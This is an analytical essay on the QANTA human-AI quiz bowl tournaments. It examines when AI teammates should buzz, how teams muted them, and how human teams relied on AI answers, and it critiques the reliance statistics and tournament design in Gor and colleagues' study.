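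The shares are also less certain than they look. The 1,440 team answers are spread over 420 bonus parts, an average of 3.4 per part, so a single answer can change the measured human accuracy on that part by about 30 points. If people and AI each have a 50 per cent chance of answering a part correctly, and three human teams attempt it, the teams will all be right or all be wrong a quarter of the time. If the AI's measured accuracy is 50 per cent, the part will then count as harder for one side, although it is equally hard for both.

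### Why the 2026 event added images

One of the 2025 questions that QANTA lists as most adversarial combined several works by the painter René Magritte, and the answer was "apple". People often worked this out about halfway through the question, while several AI systems guessed "skull". QANTA calls the question multimodal (combining text with another medium), but Gor and colleagues describe their study as text-only, so the players may have had only a verbal description of the paintings.

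Gor and colleagues observe that the AI systems outperformed the human teams on text. They argue that collaboration matters more where AI still lags, such as in combining text and images. In announcing the tournaments scheduled for 27 and 28 June 2026, QANTA likewise notes that experts "read images naturally". Adding photographs, maps, diagrams and artworks to the clues was therefore a way to get more questions on which humans could correct the AI.

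The instructions to writers are meant to protect that advantage. QANTA's *What's a Pyramidal Adversarial Question* warns that models may already have seen famous images, and suggests cropping, redrawing or annotating them. It also tells writers that neither the text nor the image alone should be enough to solve the question. This rule is hard to reconcile with QANTA's separate 2026 guidelines, which say that skilled players should be able to answer from the text that comes before an image. A strong AI might also answer such a question from the text alone, and the image would then add nothing to the human's advantage.

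### What selected questions can show

Gor and colleagues say they used adversarial writing to create opportunities for complementarity. A gain on such questions shows that complementarity is possible, but not how common it is, because a team's overall result depends on the share of questions that are harder for AI. Suppose a team outscores its AI by 40 percentage points on those questions and falls 4 points behind it on all others. If 11 per cent of the questions are harder for AI, the team is 0.8 points ahead overall. If only 5 per cent are, the same team is 1.8 points behind.

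AI tests often select questions this way. *WorldBench* (2026) consists of image questions that at least one leading model got wrong, and *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) leaves out questions that models solve easily or that people find too hard. This is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but if a researcher used such a set to compare a mixed team with its AI, the selection may have lowered the AI's score.

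There is still a good argument for selecting questions. Bansal and colleagues matched the accuracy of people and AI to test whether explanations help a team, because they thought explanations that failed under favourable conditions would be even less likely to succeed elsewhere. They found that explanations had no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence. The favourable conditions make this negative result more informative, but a positive result would have needed a further test on ordinary questions.

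Gor and colleagues acknowledge that AI failures may be less predictable outside their tournaments, but they say their design advice, which includes better calibrated confidence and explanations that cite evidence, should still apply. This is plausible, since the advice concerns how people judge an AI's suggestions rather than how often the AI is wrong. But the choice of questions could affect that judgement too, because players who keep seeing questions written to provoke confident mistakes may learn to distrust an AI's confidence more than they would elsewhere.

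The organisers could test both the size of the gain and the design advice by drawing new questions at random from an ordinary tournament, mixing them into the same games without telling the players which were which, and reporting the results separately. They already had suitable material in 2025, when they ranked the competing AI systems on 80 questions of each type from a recent set of normal tournament difficulty. If a second set of questions is too expensive, they could at least publish the team's gain for each of the four difficulty categories, so that other researchers can estimate the result for a different mix of categories.

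## Deciding when an AI teammate may buzz

A confident mistake does the most damage on a tossup because a team has only one buzz per question, a rule that QANTA's *Rules Overview* (2026) keeps from 2025. An AI can use up that buzz on a wrong answer when its human teammates would have known the right one a sentence later. A team therefore has to decide whether to let its AI buzz at all and, if so, how confident the AI should be first.

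### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the AI's current guess is right. If only the tossup's own points count, a buzz gains 10 points with probability p and loses 5 with probability 1 − p. Its average value is 10p − 5(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/3. QANTA's 2026 rules give human players roughly the same figure, with the condition "if the other side might still miss".

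A fuller calculation needs three more quantities, all counted as changes in the team's lead over its opponents:

- B is the number of points the team expects from the bonus if it wins the tossup.
- L is the number of points the opponents can expect, from the tossup and their own bonus, once the team is locked out.
- W is the value of waiting, meaning the lead the team can expect to gain on this question if the AI does not buzz now.

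A buzz is then worth p(10 + B) − (1 − p)(5 + L) on average. The AI should buzz if this is at least W, which is the case when

p ≥ (5 + L + W) ÷ (15 + B + L)

Suppose each team expects to score half of the 30 bonus points, and the opponents would answer the tossup 60 per cent of the time after a lockout. Then B is 15 and L is 0.6 × 25, which is also 15.

| What the calculation includes | B | L | W | Threshold |
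|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tossup points only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| The team's bonus | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| The opponents' gain as well | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.44 |
| A positive value of waiting as well | 15 | 15 | 5 | 0.56 |

The bonus lowers the threshold by making a right answer more valuable, and the opponents' gain raises it by making a wrong answer worse. With W at zero, the two effects cancel out when L is half of B, and the threshold is again exactly one-third. If B is 15, this happens when the opponents have a 30 per cent chance of answering correctly after the lockout. Tossups end with their easiest clues, so the opponents' chance is probably higher than that in most games, which would make one-third too low. B also depends on the rules. In 2026, for example, a team that looks at AI answers on a bonus earns only half the points, so a team that needs this help has less to gain from winning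 the tossup.

The formula applies when the team wants to maximize its expected lead. Near the end of a game, a team that is far behind may sensibly buzz with a lower probability of being correct, because it needs a large swing to win.

Once its opponents have buzzed and answered wrongly, a team should wait until the end of the question to buzz. Under the 2026 rules, it then loses nothing for a wrong answer but still has only one attempt. Nobody can buzz before it, and later clues can only help. An AI that kept to its usual threshold would miss those clues and gain nothing by buzzing early. It might even repeat the opponents' wrong answer, because under the rules human players hear that answer but computer players learn only that someone made an error.

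### How a human teammate raises the threshold

The value of waiting, W, depends on who else could answer. Suppose an AI is 50 per cent sure halfway through a tossup. With B and L at 15, a buzz is worth 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 20 = 2.5 points. If the AI has no teammates and waits, it and the opponents might each have a 40 per cent chance of winning the tossup. W is then zero, so the AI should buzz.

If the AI also has a human teammate who knows the subject, the team's chance of winning the tossup by waiting might rise to 50 per cent and the opponents' chance might fall to 30 per cent. Ignoring penalties for later wrong buzzes, W is (0.5 − 0.3) × 25 = 5 points. Buzzing now would leave the team 2.5 points worse off on average, even though the AI is as likely to be right as before.

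An AI tuned for solo play will therefore tend to buzz too early for a team with capable humans. The organisers' scoring encouraged builders to tune their systems this way in 2025. Before the tournaments, the organisers ranked tossup systems by simulating games against records of when people had buzzed. According to QANTA's *Human-AI Cooperative QA Leaderboard* (2026), a system gains 1 point for a right answer ahead of the human, loses half a point for a wrong one, and scores zero if it does not buzz. Everyone in these records counts as an opponent, so a system that holds back scores zero even when a human teammate would have answered correctly and earned a real team 10 points and a bonus. QANTA told builders that live matches would decide the final ranking, but they could use only the simulated score to compare versions beforehand.

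QANTA's *Computer Rules* (2026) reward early answers even more strongly. They add 3 points for a right answer in the first quarter of the question, and another 2 if it comes at the first possible moment. In a live game, a right answer is worth 10 points whenever it comes.

To use any threshold, a system also needs a good estimate of p. In *Quizbowl*, Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019) divided the task between a guesser, which proposes an answer, and a buzzer, which decides after each word whether to commit to it. Their simplest buzzer acted as soon as the guesser's confidence passed a fixed level, but this did not work well because the guesser was often overconfident. They therefore trained the buzzer on other signs, such as the gap between the leading guesses and whether the top guess kept changing.

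Rodriguez and colleagues trained it to buzz as soon as its guess was right, without considering the opponents. They note that a player who could foresee the opponents' answers would do better by sometimes waiting for them to make a mistake. This would raise W, as a good teammate does, but neither strategy takes a teammate into account.

Das and Provath (2026), in *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning*, describe a QANTA entry with a similar calibration problem. Their calculation of a buzz's value, p − 0.5(1 − p), implies a threshold of one-third. To be safe, they let the system buzz only when its stated confidence was at least 90 per cent. It buzzed on 94.2 per cent of questions and was right on 72.5 per cent of those buzzes, so its stated confidence was too high. That accuracy is above every threshold in the table, but it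 is an average, and some of the buzzes may have come when the system's real chance of being right was well below 44 per cent.

Researchers value buzzes as a sign of confidence because players risk points on them, but a buzz shows only that a player's confidence has passed their own threshold. A player who buzzes at 45 per cent confidence with a weak teammate and waits for 60 per cent with a strong one may be equally well calibrated in both games.

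### Leaving the buzzer to the human

Organisers can prevent premature AI buzzes by letting only the human buzz. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) tested such an interface in *What can AI do for me?*. Tossups appeared word by word, and the computer updated its output every four words. A player might see the computer's ten best guesses with scores, passages that supported the top guess, highlighted words linking the question to those passages, some combination of these, or nothing. The researchers varied the display at random from question to question, which let them compare the same player with and without each kind of help. They analysed 1,983 answers from 30 experienced quiz bowl players and 600 from 30 novices recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

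Without help, the novices buzzed much later than the experts. With help, they buzzed at about the same point as the experts but were right less often, and Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that they trusted the computer too much. The experts did not buzz significantly more aggressively with help, but they gave more right answers early in the question. On a tossup about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, three experts who saw the supporting text answered correctly before the halfway point, while the earliest right answer without it came 72 per cent of the way through. Experts sometimes distrusted good help, though, and three of them rejected the correct guess "Copernicus", perhaps because the supporting passage contained a confusing "not".

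The experts also competed against each other, while the novices had no opponents and lost no points by waiting. The best way for novices to maximize their scores was to hear the whole question, so their early buzzes look like mistakes. But each novice had to answer at least 20 questions, and some may have used the computer's guesses to finish sooner.

Players saw the computer's guesses before they buzzed, so the experiment measured whether they adopted those guesses under time pressure. It could not show whether they would have let the computer commit them to an answer they had not seen.

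### Muting in the 2025 tournaments

The 2025 tournaments let AI teammates buzz, and the humans could stop them only by muting them. *2025 human teams* (2025), the invitation to players, warned against choosing computers that "neg", quiz bowl slang for interrupting with a wrong answer. After one team's AI mistook Christ for Willy Wonka, the team immediately asked to mute it.

Gor and colleagues report that 20.0 per cent of the humans' buzzes were wrong, against 29.4 per cent of the AIs'. They interpret this as evidence that the humans were better calibrated, but the error rate also depends on how much risk a player accepts. A perfectly calibrated player who buzzes at 60 per cent confidence will be wrong more often than one who waits for 90 per cent.

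The AIs' buzzes may still have been worthwhile despite their error rate. At 70.6 per cent accuracy, an average buzz was worth 5.6 points on the tossup alone, or 11.8 points if B and L were both 15. Muting an AI of average accuracy would have made sense only if the team could expect to gain more by waiting. *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026) reports that on a recent set of quiz bowl questions, the AI was right about 70 per cent of the time and people about 55 per cent. But even a more accurate player can hurt its team by using the team's only buzz too soon.

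The averages also hide differences between systems and between subjects, and teams responded to both. An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. Muting rates ranged from 30 to 100 per cent, depending on the theme of the round. Teams muted the AIs more on music and spatial reasoning, where the AIs did badly, and let them play on literature and military history, where they did well.

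The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more tossup points per game by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active throughout. These teams achieved 79 per cent of the gain possible for an oracle that knew every question and every AI answer in advance. The ninth team, which had strong human players, muted its AIs too much and missed points they would have won.

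The teams' timing looks much worse than their results. They muted an AI at the best moment 9 per cent of the time, too late 73 per cent of the time and too early 18 per cent of the time. The early mutes came 9.8 questions too soon on average, or about half a game. Gor and colleagues describe the late mutes as over-reliance and the early ones as under-reliance, although a team that mutes an AI has no answer to accept or reject when it does so.

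Gor and colleagues also say that the average mute came 3.4 questions too early, which is impossible if their other figures are right. Each late mute was at least one question late, so the average could be at most about one question early. The number of mutes is also unclear. If every mute lasted for the rest of the game, 24 games with four AI teammates each would allow at most 96 mutes, so the figure of about 150 muting decisions must include something else, perhaps repeated requests or decisions to leave an AI active.

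Even a sensible team would often be late by this standard. An oracle can mute an AI just before its first harmful error, but a team may have no reason to distrust the AI until it has made that error, and would then be one question late even if it reacted at once. A fairer benchmark would be the best policy based on what the team had seen so far, like the rational decision-maker that Guo and colleagues use to judge reliance on advice. Since the teams captured most of the available gain despite so many late mutes, most of the delays probably did little harm.

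### What would have happened without the AI's buzz?

To measure the value of muting, the researchers had to estimate the results of games that never took place. At each of the 20 moments in a game when a team could mute an AI, they compared the tossup points the team would have scored with the AI muted and with it active. When the AI was muted, part of this estimate is straightforward because the systems produce a guess and a decision about buzzing after every word. A researcher can therefore work out when the muted AI would have buzzed and whether it would have been right.

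The effect of muting an active AI is harder to estimate when it buzzed early and answered wrongly, because its team could no longer answer and nobody knows what the humans would have said. Suppose the AI's wrong answer lost 5 points. If a human would later have answered correctly, muting the AI would have gained the team 15 tossup points, the 5 it lost and the 10 the human would have won. If nobody on the team would have answered, muting would have gained 5 points. If a human would also have interrupted with a wrong answer, muting would have gained nothing. Gor and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that removing an early wrong answer helps the team. It usually does, but the gain could be anywhere from 0 to 15 points.

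When the AI gives a right answer early, we also can't tell whether the humans knew it. If a teammate would have given the same answer two sentences later, before the opponents buzzed, the team would have lost no points by muting the AI. An estimate that counts every right AI answer as 10 points lost through muting would therefore overstate the harm of muting. This could change the assessment of the strong team that seemed to mute too much, because its players were probably the most likely to find the answer themselves.

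The estimate also leaves out bonuses. With B and L at 15, including them would raise the value of a right buzz from 10 to 25 points and the loss from a wrong one from 5 to 20. The loss grows by a larger factor, so muting error-prone AIs would look more worthwhile.

The organisers could reduce the uncertainty with data they already have, because most of the tossups came up in several games. If an AI spoiled a question in one game, human buzzes on it in the others would give some idea of how often people could answer it later. A better method would be to mute AIs at random on some tossups and compare the team scores. This would give a fair estimate of the average effect, though it still wouldn't show what a human would have said on a particular question. But teams would lose some control over their AIs, and the experiment would need many more games.

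### What a mute says about a team's beliefs

A team that mutes an AI for good reasons believes that the AI's remaining buzzes are worth less, on average, than waiting. This belief depends on the team's own ability as well as the AI's. Strong players may mute an AI they consider excellent because they expect to answer most questions themselves, while weak players may keep an AI that they know makes many mistakes. A researcher who used muting rates to measure trust would wrongly conclude that the strong players distrust their AI and the weak players trust theirs.

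A mute also covers all the remaining questions at once. Suppose that five history and five music tossups remain, and the team expects its AI to buzz on all of them and to be right on 90 per cent of the history questions and 40 per cent of the music questions. With B and L at 15, each history buzz is worth 20.5 points and each music buzz −2. If the humans are good enough that waiting is worth 10 points on every question, the AI gains the team 10.5 points on each history question and loses it 12 on each music question. The team should mute the AI, even though it would let the AI play every history question if it could, and the record would include only the mute, not the team's trust in the AI on history.

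The themed packets of 2025 reduced this problem, because the questions in a game had more in common than usual. But a researcher still cannot infer from a mute what the team thought about the next question. Leaving an AI active is just as ambiguous, since the humans may have trusted it, been undecided, or not thought about it. Gor and colleagues recommend controls that let people switch an AI on or off by topic or difficulty. They also warn that requiring the humans to take explicit action to mute an AI may have affected how often teams did so.

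### Three modes in 2026

The 2026 rules added an option for humans to buzz on an AI's behalf, which lets them control it question by question. AIs have full autonomy by default, and a team that prefers human control or muting chooses it before the game. The team can change its choice at half-time and can bring back a muted AI, which the 2025 rules did not allow. The captain can also mute an AI between tossups.

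Humans who buzz for an AI can weigh its stated confidence against things its builder could not have known, such as how well their own team knows the subject and how strong the opponents are. If they notice that one AI is right only 70 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 90 per cent, they can require higher confidence before buzzing for it than they would for a better calibrated AI. They can also hold the AI back until the last clue after the opponents answer wrongly. But they can only weigh an AI's confidence if it shows a useful figure, and QANTA lets submitted systems omit one.

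Human-controlled buzzing also gives researchers a much more detailed record of delegation. Each time the humans buzz for the AI, they accept its answer to one question at a known level of stated confidence. With enough of these decisions, researchers could estimate the stated confidence each team requires from each AI, and see whether it changes after a mistake. Decisions not to buzz are harder to interpret. A team that doesn't buzz when the AI's stated confidence is 95 per cent may distrust the AI, or its players may have been too busy thinking about the clues to look at the display.

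Teams choose their own mode, so comparing scores across modes would not show which mode works best. Confident players, for example, might prefer to control the buzzer and would probably score well in any mode. Organisers could avoid this problem by assigning each team one mode at random for the first half and a different one after the half-time break, then comparing the team's scores in the two halves.

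## Recording what people do with AI advice

A mute applies to every remaining tossup, so researchers learn little from it about how a team judges a single AI answer. Bonus questions are more informative because the team answers every part twice, once before and once after seeing suggestions from its two AI teammates.

The first answer records what the humans would have said without the AI, which the muting data do not show. Gor and colleagues argue that comparing the two answers isolates the AI's causal effect. It nearly does, because the same people answer the same question moments apart, so a difference in skill or difficulty cannot explain a change. But they have also had longer to think by the second answer, and a player may remember the right name without any help. The organisers could measure the effect of this extra time by giving teams the same amount on some randomly chosen parts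 without showing them the AI answers.

The record also contains only the answer the team agreed on. If one player suggests the right answer and the others overrule her, the team's first answer counts as wrong. If an AI then makes the same suggestion and the team accepts it, the AI seems to have supplied knowledge that the team already had. AI suggestions can also draw teams away from a right answer they have discussed. QANTA describes this happening on a bonus part whose answer was Luxembourg City, where the AI suggestions included Bonn and Brussels. This is over-reliance by the usual definition only if the team had settled on Luxembourg first. QANTA's 2026 rules encourage each player to write down an answer before the discussion. These notes would settle such cases, but the organisers do not collect them.

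### Accuracy before and after advice

Gor and colleagues report these results for the bonus parts:

| Answer | Share right |
|---|---|
| The humans' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AIs on each question | 77.6% |
| Any of the three answers | 81.2% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The final answers beat the first ones by 38.9 percentage points, a very large augmentation gain. Whether the teams also achieved complementarity depends on the AI's score. Picking one of a team's two AIs at random sets too low a baseline, because one might be good and the other bad. The figure of 77.6 per cent is a stricter baseline. It assumes someone who always knows which of the two AIs to follow, so neither AI could have scored higher on the same questions. Taken together, the nine teams therefore did better than the best members they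 had drafted.

In the same figures, both AIs were right on 41.2 per cent of the parts, exactly one was right on 36.4 per cent, and neither was right on 22.4 per cent. The humans were right and both AIs wrong on only 3.6 per cent, or about 52 of the 1,440 answers. The gain therefore came much less from humans supplying answers that the AIs lacked than from humans choosing the right AI when the two disagreed. They could often do this with knowledge too vague to produce an answer unaided. It would also be useful to test a pair of AIs with no humans and a simple rule for choosing between them, such as always taking the more confident one.

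The final answers were also right slightly more often than at least one of the three earlier answers was. A team could not have achieved this just by choosing among those three, so the result meets even Ferrario's stricter standard. Gor and colleagues give 5.5 per cent as the share of cases in which the team was right after everyone had been wrong. If they mean 5.5 per cent of all parts, the teams found about 79 new right answers and lost about 72 that someone had given. If they mean 5.5 per cent of the parts that everyone had missed, the teams found about 15 and lost about 8, which is too few to fit the roughly 50 reliance errors in their own table.

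Some of the new answers may only seem new because human judges marked the teams' answers, while an automatic program, PEDANTS, marked the AIs' answers. If PEDANTS rejected a correct AI answer because of its wording, and the judges accepted it once the team had adopted it, the team would get credit for an answer that nobody seemed to have. Such errors would also make the AIs look weaker than they were, and the team's lead over the better AI on each question is only 4.1 points. Marking every answer the same way would remove this doubt.

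### The missing baseline

The mixed teams beat the AIs they had, but they may not have beaten the best AI in the competition. Gor and colleagues give no figure for the best agent on the questions the teams played. If it had answered 80 per cent of them correctly, the top of the range they report for the agents, the teams would have been ahead by 1.7 points, or about 24 answers out of 1,440. With a margin that small, an organiser could reasonably consider letting the best agent answer everything.

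QANTA's results page lists BlackRaven as the top AI system but does not give its accuracy. The released dataset includes the AI answers, so other researchers could calculate each agent's score on the questions it played. But these scores would not be directly comparable because the agents played different packets. A fairer method would be to run every agent on all 420 parts and weight each part by the number of times human teams attempted it.

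Choosing the best agent after seeing the results would also favour the AI, because the highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck. The organisers could instead use the agent they ranked first before the tournament as the baseline, since they would have chosen it at the time.

Newer agents are likely to set a higher baseline. The most accurate entry on QANTA's 2026 leaderboard answers 89.8 per cent of bonus parts correctly, but the questions are different, so this figure cannot replace the missing one.

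### Where the reliance errors occurred

Gor and colleagues report under-reliance of 3.9 per cent and over-reliance of 1.7 per cent. Both rates look very low, but they average many easy decisions with a few hard ones. The counts of errors in this table follow from the percentages and case numbers that the researchers give:

| | Cases | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under-reliance** | 998 | 39 | 3.9% |
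| One AI gave the same wrong answer as the humans | 31 | 20 | 64.5% |
| Neither AI did | 967 | 19 | 2.0% |
| **Over-reliance** | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |
| At least one AI gave the same right answer as the humans | 604 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Neither AI did | 62 | 8 | 12.9% |

About half of the under-reliance errors came from 31 cases in which one AI repeated the humans' wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Most of the over-reliance errors came from the 62 cases in which the humans were right and neither AI agreed with them. When the humans were confident in a wrong first answer, they failed to adopt a right one 16.9 per cent of the time, compared with 1.1 per cent when they were unsure or had no answer.

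Gor and colleagues attribute the 64.5 per cent to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But an AI's agreement is usually good evidence. Their table implies at least 183 cases in which the humans were right, one AI agreed and the other did not. A team that always kept its answer when exactly one AI agreed would have been right in at least 85 per cent of such cases where the team or an AI had the right answer. The real teams did better than this, because they gave up 11 of the 31 wrong answers and at most 3 of the right ones. A rational decision-maker with the same information might well have kept many of the same 20 wrong answers. To demonstrate bias, researchers would have to show that teams kept their answers even when the evidence on the screen favoured the other AI.

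The table also conflicts with Gor and colleagues' statement that over-reliance rises above 10 per cent when the two AIs agree on a wrong answer. It shows no over-reliance errors in the 421 cases in which the AIs agreed. All 11 errors occurred when they disagreed, so the 12.9 per cent must come from teams that saw two different answers and abandoned their own right one.

Some mistakes count towards neither rate. Suppose a team starts with a wrong answer, sees one right and one wrong AI answer, and switches to the wrong one. It has failed to adopt the correct answer, but the formula for under-reliance counts only teams that did not switch. The researchers report separately that teams who did not know the answer picked the right AI 83.3 per cent of the time, so about one such choice in six was wrong. The rates can also miss harm when the humans and the AIs are all wrong. On a question about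 Bruegel's painting *Peasant Wedding*, QANTA reports that the humans were considering "pies" and that confident AI guesses, which included "pies" and "loaves of bread", pushed them further from the right answer, "bowls". The advice may have stopped them from finding it, but neither rate counts this case because neither the humans nor the AIs had the right answer.

### Case numbers that do not fit the definitions

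The 998 and 666 cases add up to 1,664, but the researchers recorded only 1,440 answers. If 42.8 per cent of those first answers were right, about 616 were right and 824 wrong, so both case counts are too high even before any exclusions.

The definitions should make them even lower. Under-reliance requires the humans to be wrong and an AI's guess or explanation to contain the right answer, while over-reliance requires the humans to be right and at least one AI to be wrong. But the table appears to divide all first answers into wrong and right, using a larger set of records than the 1,440. In at least 359 of the 666 over-reliance cases, both AIs agreed with the humans' right answer, so the team saw no wrong advice.

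Removing such cases raises the rates. The 11 over-reliance errors then come from between 245 and 307 cases, a rate of 3.6 to 4.5 per cent. For under-reliance, the accuracy figures imply that an AI guess was right on about two-thirds of the 998 parts that the humans first got wrong. That is about 670 cases, so the 39 errors give a rate of 5.8 per cent. The researchers also report that humans adopted a correct AI answer 94.4 per cent of the time, which implies a similar rate of 5.6 per cent. The corrected rates are still low, but the under-reliance rate is roughly one and a half times the published figure, and the over-reliance rate is more than twice the published figure.

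The version Gor and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 has slightly different results, with final accuracy at 81.4 per cent, under-reliance at 3.7 per cent and over-reliance at 1.5 per cent. For the cases in which one AI confirmed a wrong answer, it gives 60.7 per cent in most places and 57.6 per cent in the introduction. With so few cases, reclassifying two or three answers can produce such differences.

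### What swayed the teams

To find out why teams chose as they did, one of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted which evidence the players mentioned. The analysis covers 682 decisions in which the team revised its answer, had a real choice and had at least one right answer available. In 375 of these, or 55 per cent, the two AIs agreed and the team adopted their answer. In the other 307, the players relied on the following:

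| Reason for the choice | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Their own knowledge | 75.2% | 90.9% |
| An AI's explanation | 9.8% | 83.3% |
| No clear reason | 7.2% | 50.0% |
| An AI's reputation | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| An AI's stated confidence | 3.6% | 54.5% |

Teams that followed two AIs that agreed were right every time, largely because of the selection of cases. The researchers left out cases where both AIs gave the same wrong answer and the humans were wrong too, because no right answer was available. The perfect score therefore shows only that no team gave up a right answer for a wrong one that both AIs gave. It does not show that two AIs are always right when they agree.

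Gor and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is barely better than chance for choosing between answers, and they recommend putting different systems' confidence on a common scale. The recommendation makes sense, because one system's 90 per cent may mean the same as another's 70. But the evidence from these decisions is thin, since 3.6 per cent of 307 is only 11 decisions, of which 6 were right. Confidence figures may also have influenced players who didn't mention them.

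The researchers also examined what made an explanation persuasive. They measured 57 features of each one, including its length, whether it contained quotation marks and how many words it shared with the question. GPT-4o rated eight of these features, such as how well the explanation showed understanding of the question. The researchers then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and, separately, which of two explanations the humans would choose.

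Understanding of the question best predicted whether the AI was right, with 76 per cent of predictions correct. The presence of quotation marks best predicted the humans' choice, at 70 per cent, but was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Citing specific clues as evidence was the only feature of the explanations that ranked high as a predictor of both. In one online game, the AI Magicarp agreed with the players' answer at 95 per cent confidence, while another AI gave a different answer at 80 per cent. A player preferred the second AI's citation because it came from the question itself, and the team switched to that AI's answer, which was right.

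These comparisons do not establish that quotation marks persuade people. Each AI had its own style, so an AI that often used quotation marks might also have had a good reputation or given more plausible answers. GPT-4o might also have rated an explanation more highly because it recognised the answer as right, in which case its ratings would partly reflect its judgement of the answer. At the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, about three of the 57 features would pass each test by chance even if none had any predictive value. Researchers could test what persuades people by showing different teams the same AI answer with different explanations, chosen at random.

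### Did teams improve with practice?

Gor and colleagues report that the share of inaccurate bonus answers fell from 28 to 18 per cent over the rounds. Teams also became more likely to adopt a correct AI answer when one was available. When the two AIs disagreed, teams' success rate at picking the correct one rose from 27.1 to 75.0 per cent. Both figures are below the overall average of 83.3 per cent, so they probably describe only the hardest questions, where the researchers found the clearest improvement. In the July version, the final figure is 87.5 per cent instead of 75.0, which suggests that it is based on few answers.

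The teams' choices of AI teammates also suggest that they learned from earlier games. At the in-person event, the teams' ranking of the AIs by preference correlated strongly with the AIs' ranking by points earned (0.76, where 1 means identical rankings). The correlation was weaker online, at 0.57, and each figure is based on only eight systems. Gor and colleagues note that people discussed the AIs informally more often in person, so some players may have learned from other teams.

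The improvement in accuracy is harder to attribute to learning. Each round had its own theme, and a later theme may have suited the players or the AIs better. The tournaments also ended with knockout play-offs, so weaker teams had dropped out by the last rounds, and the play-off draft gave the remaining teams more freedom to choose their AIs. Any of these changes could raise accuracy even if no team had become better at judging advice. A study could separate learning from most of these effects by giving teams the packets in different orders and following only teams that played every round.

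Being good at quiz bowl did not make a team good at using AI. Some of the strongest human teams refused too much good advice, some of the weakest accepted too much bad advice, and teams in the middle had the best balance. Nine teams are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result fits what the researchers told Maryland Today. They had expected players to rely too much on the AIs and were surprised by how often skilled players trusted their own knowledge over conflicting AI answers, frequently with good reason.

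### A first answer that earns no points

The before-and-after comparison depends on the humans trying to get the first answer right, but in 2025 a correct first answer earned them nothing. A team that expected help a few seconds later had little reason to search its memory for an obscure name. One team liked to say "AI, take the wheel" when it adopted an AI answer.

The results show some signs of low effort. In about half of all cases, the humans had no first answer or were unsure of it. Judging from the case numbers for over-reliance and under-reliance, the first answer was right in only about 4 per cent of these cases, compared with 78 per cent of the cases where the humans were confident. The questions were hard, and in many of these cases the humans must simply not have known the answer. But a wrong answer on a bonus carries no penalty, so a team playing for points would always offer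 its best guess, and experienced players' best guesses would probably be right more than 4 per cent of the time.

Suppose the humans would have answered another 100 of the 1,440 parts correctly if their first answers had counted. Their solo accuracy would rise from 42.8 to 49.7 per cent, and the augmentation gain would fall from 38.9 to 32.0 points. The comparison with the AIs would not change, because the AIs would still be the stronger members. Low effort would also make the humans look better at taking advice, because each answer they did not bother to find counts as wrong, and they then get credit for adopting the AI's answer.

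The same problem affects the ranking of AI builders. QANTA's announced score for bonus systems is the gain over the humans alone, so an AI would seem more helpful if it were paired with lazy humans. QANTA's leaderboard avoids depending on human effort by using a language model, GPT-4o mini, as a simulated player. But a simulated player may rely on advice very differently from a person. GPT-4o mini adopted about half the suggestions of one entry that was right on only 10.7 per cent of parts, and the simulated player's accuracy fell by 31 points.

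Most players probably made some effort, because they were experienced competitors, they had to discuss the question anyway, and a team that has worked out its own answer is better able to judge the AI's. Researchers can also check how much the results depend on the doubtful cases by looking only at confident first answers. Under-reliance is then 16.9 per cent and over-reliance 1.3 per cent. This under-reliance rate is more than four times the headline figure, which includes easy decisions to accept help when the team had little or no answer of its own. Including those decisions hides much of the difficulty people had in giving up a wrong answer.

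In 2026, QANTA began awarding full points to teams that commit to their first answer without seeing the AI's. That gives teams a reason to try on the first answer, but researchers no longer see how a team would have responded to advice it chose not to look at. The organisers could instead collect answers before and after teams see the AI's on every part, then toss a coin to decide which one earns the points, so that teams have the same reason to get each one right.

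## Using handicaps to balance teams and price help

QANTA's 2026 scoring for bonuses is a handicap, because a team gives up points to look at the AI answers. The tournament also lets the team with the worst record draft its AI teammates first, which helps to balance the teams, and sends images to computers later than to people, to allow for human reaction time. All three handicaps complicate the results. The draft affects which humans play with which AIs, the delay affects what each player knows when someone buzzes, and the loss of points affects how often people want help.

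### Letting the weakest team choose first

In the draft before each in-person round in 2025, teams picked AIs in order from the lowest score to the highest, and then in reverse order. With four teams and eight AIs, the weakest team would get the first and eighth picks and the strongest team the fourth and fifth. If all the teams agreed on which AIs were best, every team's pair would have the same average rank. The weakest team would still have an advantage, because it could mute its worse AI on tossups and ignore it on bonuses, while no other team could use the best AI.

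QANTA's 2026 draft favours weak teams much more. The captain of the team with the worst win record picks two AIs at once, then the next-worst team picks two, and so on. The order reverses only if AIs are left over. With four teams and eight AIs, the weakest team gets the two it considers best, and the strongest team gets the last two.

Picking first is an advantage only if teams can tell which AIs are good. Gor and colleagues converted the 2025 picks into Elo ratings, a system best known for ranking chess players, and correlated them with five measures of the AIs' performance:

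| Measure of AI performance | Online | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all buzzes | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of first buzzes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Combined points | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Bonus points | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Tossup points | 0.60 | 0.81 |

All ten correlations are positive, so the teams probably had some idea of which AIs were good. But with only eight AIs at each event, the correlations are very rough. The usual approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the combined points correlation of about 0.1 to 0.95 in person and −0.2 to 0.9 online. The difference between the two events could easily be due to chance.

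The correlations may also be partly circular. Teams chose AIs that had done well in earlier rounds, and those rounds presumably count towards the AIs' performance. Teams could also mute an AI they distrusted, which would stop it from earning tossup points. Comparing each pick with the AI's accuracy in later rounds would better test whether teams could predict performance.

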